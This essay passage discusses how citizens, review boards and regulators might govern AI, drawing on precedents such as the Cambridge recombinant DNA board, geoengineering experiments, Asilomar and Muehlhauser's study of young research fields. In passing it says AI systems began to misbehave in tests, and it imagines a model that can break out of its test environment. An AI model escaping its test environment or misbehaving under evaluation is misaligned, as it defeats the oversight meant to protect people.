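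The argument from Cambridge is that citizens could help govern AI, because residents without scientific training learned enough to write workable rules for a new science, and people can learn about AI in much the same way. There is good evidence that the residents were competent. Cambridge Day recounts that their review board reached a united recommendation despite bitter first hearings. An AI board could also hear experts on both sides, since they already disagree in public.

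An AI review board would have a harder task than the Cambridge board. Scientists could tell the Cambridge board which organisms they planned to use and how they would contain them, but AI developers often cannot say what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An AI board might therefore do better to ask what a company will test and what results would make it stop than to ask whether a future model is safe.

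### Experiments on the public

Work on geoengineering suggests another reason to involve the public. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes geoengineering as a social experiment that blurs the line between research and use. A presentation hosted by the National Academies drew a similar lesson from SPICE, the British balloon project, warning that research is hard to govern separately from deployment and that talking only about physical risk can mislead.

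Applied to AI, the argument is that developers learn much of what a system does by releasing it, so each release is partly an experiment on the people it affects. Those people should have a say in it, as patients do in a medical trial. The argument fits AI better than it fits the balloon tests. The SPICE test would have sprayed a little water over a disused airfield, whereas AI companies learn from millions of real conversations how chatbots affect people.

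The harder question is what kind of say people should have. In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Stilgoe answers that a technology as important as Schmidt expects AI to be should not be left to technology companies. Stilgoe welcomes Anthropic's invitation to 1,000 Americans to help write rules for its chatbot, but notes that the companies want help with design, not regulation.

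That criticism is fair, since a person can help decide how polite a chatbot should be without having a say in whether a company builds a more powerful one. But citizens' assemblies alone do not solve the problem, because officials can ignore their advice, as they did with the nanotechnology panels. Stilgoe also urged governments in 2023 to find out what people care about instead of fixating on existential risk, but an assembly meeting now might well choose existential risk as its subject.

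### Muehlhauser's lessons for a young field

Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 study was about how small research fields grow. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was funding research on AI risk. He chose his cases mainly for their apparent similarity to that research in mid-2016 and for the quality of the available sources.

He largely accepted Robert Baker's view that American doctors lost control of medical ethics by neglecting it. He estimated that $10–20 million in grants from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in the change. In molecular nanotechnology, he suspected that Drexler and his allies had slowed their field's growth by antagonising chemists before doing much technical work. He saw the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects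 of cold on living things threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

If these explanations are right, critics gain authority by working on questions that practitioners neglect and lose it by antagonising practitioners too early. Research on AI risk was a much smaller field than AI research itself, so its supporters should have put technical work first and stayed on good terms with AI researchers.

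In his study, Muehlhauser looked closely only at bioethics, and he warned that even that account might be substantially wrong. He was "very uncertain" whether the nanotechnologists' behaviour had made much difference. His method adds to the doubt, because he picked cases that looked like AI risk research and did not systematically compare fields that antagonised neighbouring fields with fields that did not.

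Events since 2017 fit the nanotechnology lesson poorly. Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote for the public and had little standing among practitioners, but several of the most respected AI researchers now share his central fear. AI systems became far more capable and began to misbehave in tests, whereas nobody built an assembler, which might have changed chemists' minds.

The bioethics lesson fits AI imperfectly for a different reason. AI companies hired their own alignment researchers and ethicists rather than leaving questions of safety and values to outsiders. In this respect they resemble the European doctors who kept control of medical ethics more than the American doctors who lost it.

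### Five differences between AI and the earlier cases

Private companies build most of the leading AI models. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls this a key difference from 1975, when many of the scientists worked together across universities. This difference most weakens the precedents of Asilomar and the reviews of geoengineering experiments, because these relied on researchers who needed public money or a university's approval. Cambridge's ordinance is still relevant, since it applied to everyone in the city and companies like Biogen accepted it. So is Britain's fertility authority, which licenses private clinics.

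AI also has no single experimental site. Harvard's biologists needed a laboratory in Cambridge, and the SCoPEx balloon needed a launch site. A company can train a model in one country, run it from data centres in several others and sell it almost everywhere, so local refusals like those in Cambridge and Kiruna have much less effect. Drug approval is a better precedent, because the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the American market wherever its maker tested it. A government could set similar conditions for selling an AI model, but they would not cover models that companies use only internally.

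AI changes within months. Warnock's committee took two years and Parliament took six more. Even a five-month review like Cambridge's could end after a company had replaced the model under discussion. Long inquiries can still settle questions that do not depend on the latest model, such as whether developers should need a licence. The stage gate used for SPICE suits rapid change better, because it sets conditions for the next step without requiring anyone to predict the steps after it.

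More than a billion people already use AI, so it is too late for upstream engagement on the technology as a whole. Issues in Science and Technology offers the polygraph as a warning about what happens when a flawed technology spreads first. American courts mostly kept it out of criminal trials, but a 1983 report estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year to screen people for jobs. The 1974 pause is still a useful precedent for new models, since delaying them would take nothing away from current users. Widespread use also makes the AIDS activists' example more relevant in one way, because users can discover problems that developers miss. But AIDS researchers could not run their trials without patients, whereas an AI company can easily lose a few thousand users.

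Some of AI's critics are leading practitioners. This makes the AI case less like that of Drexler, whom chemists could dismiss as someone who did not do real chemistry, and more like that of Cambridge, where Harvard's own biologists alerted the city. The main criticism of Asilomar still applies, that practitioners who raise an alarm tend to define the problem as one that practitioners can solve.

### Delay and vetoes

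Some people draw the opposite lesson and want fewer outsiders involved. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why ‘having a public conversation’ about gene editing could hinder advances* (2018) complains about constant calls for "having a conversation" before a technology can move ahead. The argument is that every extra person with a claim to be heard can slow a decision, and that organised groups are best able to use such claims. The people who would benefit from the technology are often scattered and may not know what they are losing. On this view, governments should be slow to give more people standing on AI.

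SCoPEx is the strongest evidence for this view. Four organisations wrote a letter opposing its first flight, which would have released no particles. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended suspending the flight until after public engagement in Sweden, and the balloon never flew. Meanwhile, the start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide without any committee. Physics Today reports that researchers have cancelled some publicly visible experiments "even as similar efforts advance in less visible settings". In AI, a company that publishes its plans and test results could likewise attract more opposition than a secretive rival.

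The letter was not the only reason SCoPEx ended, and giving more people a say had different effects elsewhere. The Cambridge board held up research for a few months, then recommended that it go ahead with extra safeguards. AIDS activists used their influence to get drugs to patients sooner. The Cambridge board heard both sides and had to recommend something, whereas the Swedish Space Corporation could escape the controversy by withdrawing, without anyone having to weigh what researchers might learn from the flight.

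The worry about organised groups also applies to the present arrangements, because AI companies are among the best-organised interests in the debate. More than half of the witnesses at the Senate hearings on AI had current ties to the technology industry. Excluding other people would increase the companies' share of the attention.

Delay is a more serious problem when rivals do not stop. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold findings on nuclear fission. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. A country that paused AI development alone could lose time without reducing the danger. The value of a delay also depends on what it prevents. Stopping a balloon that would release nothing protected nobody from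 physical harm, but delaying a model that can break out of its test environment might protect people.
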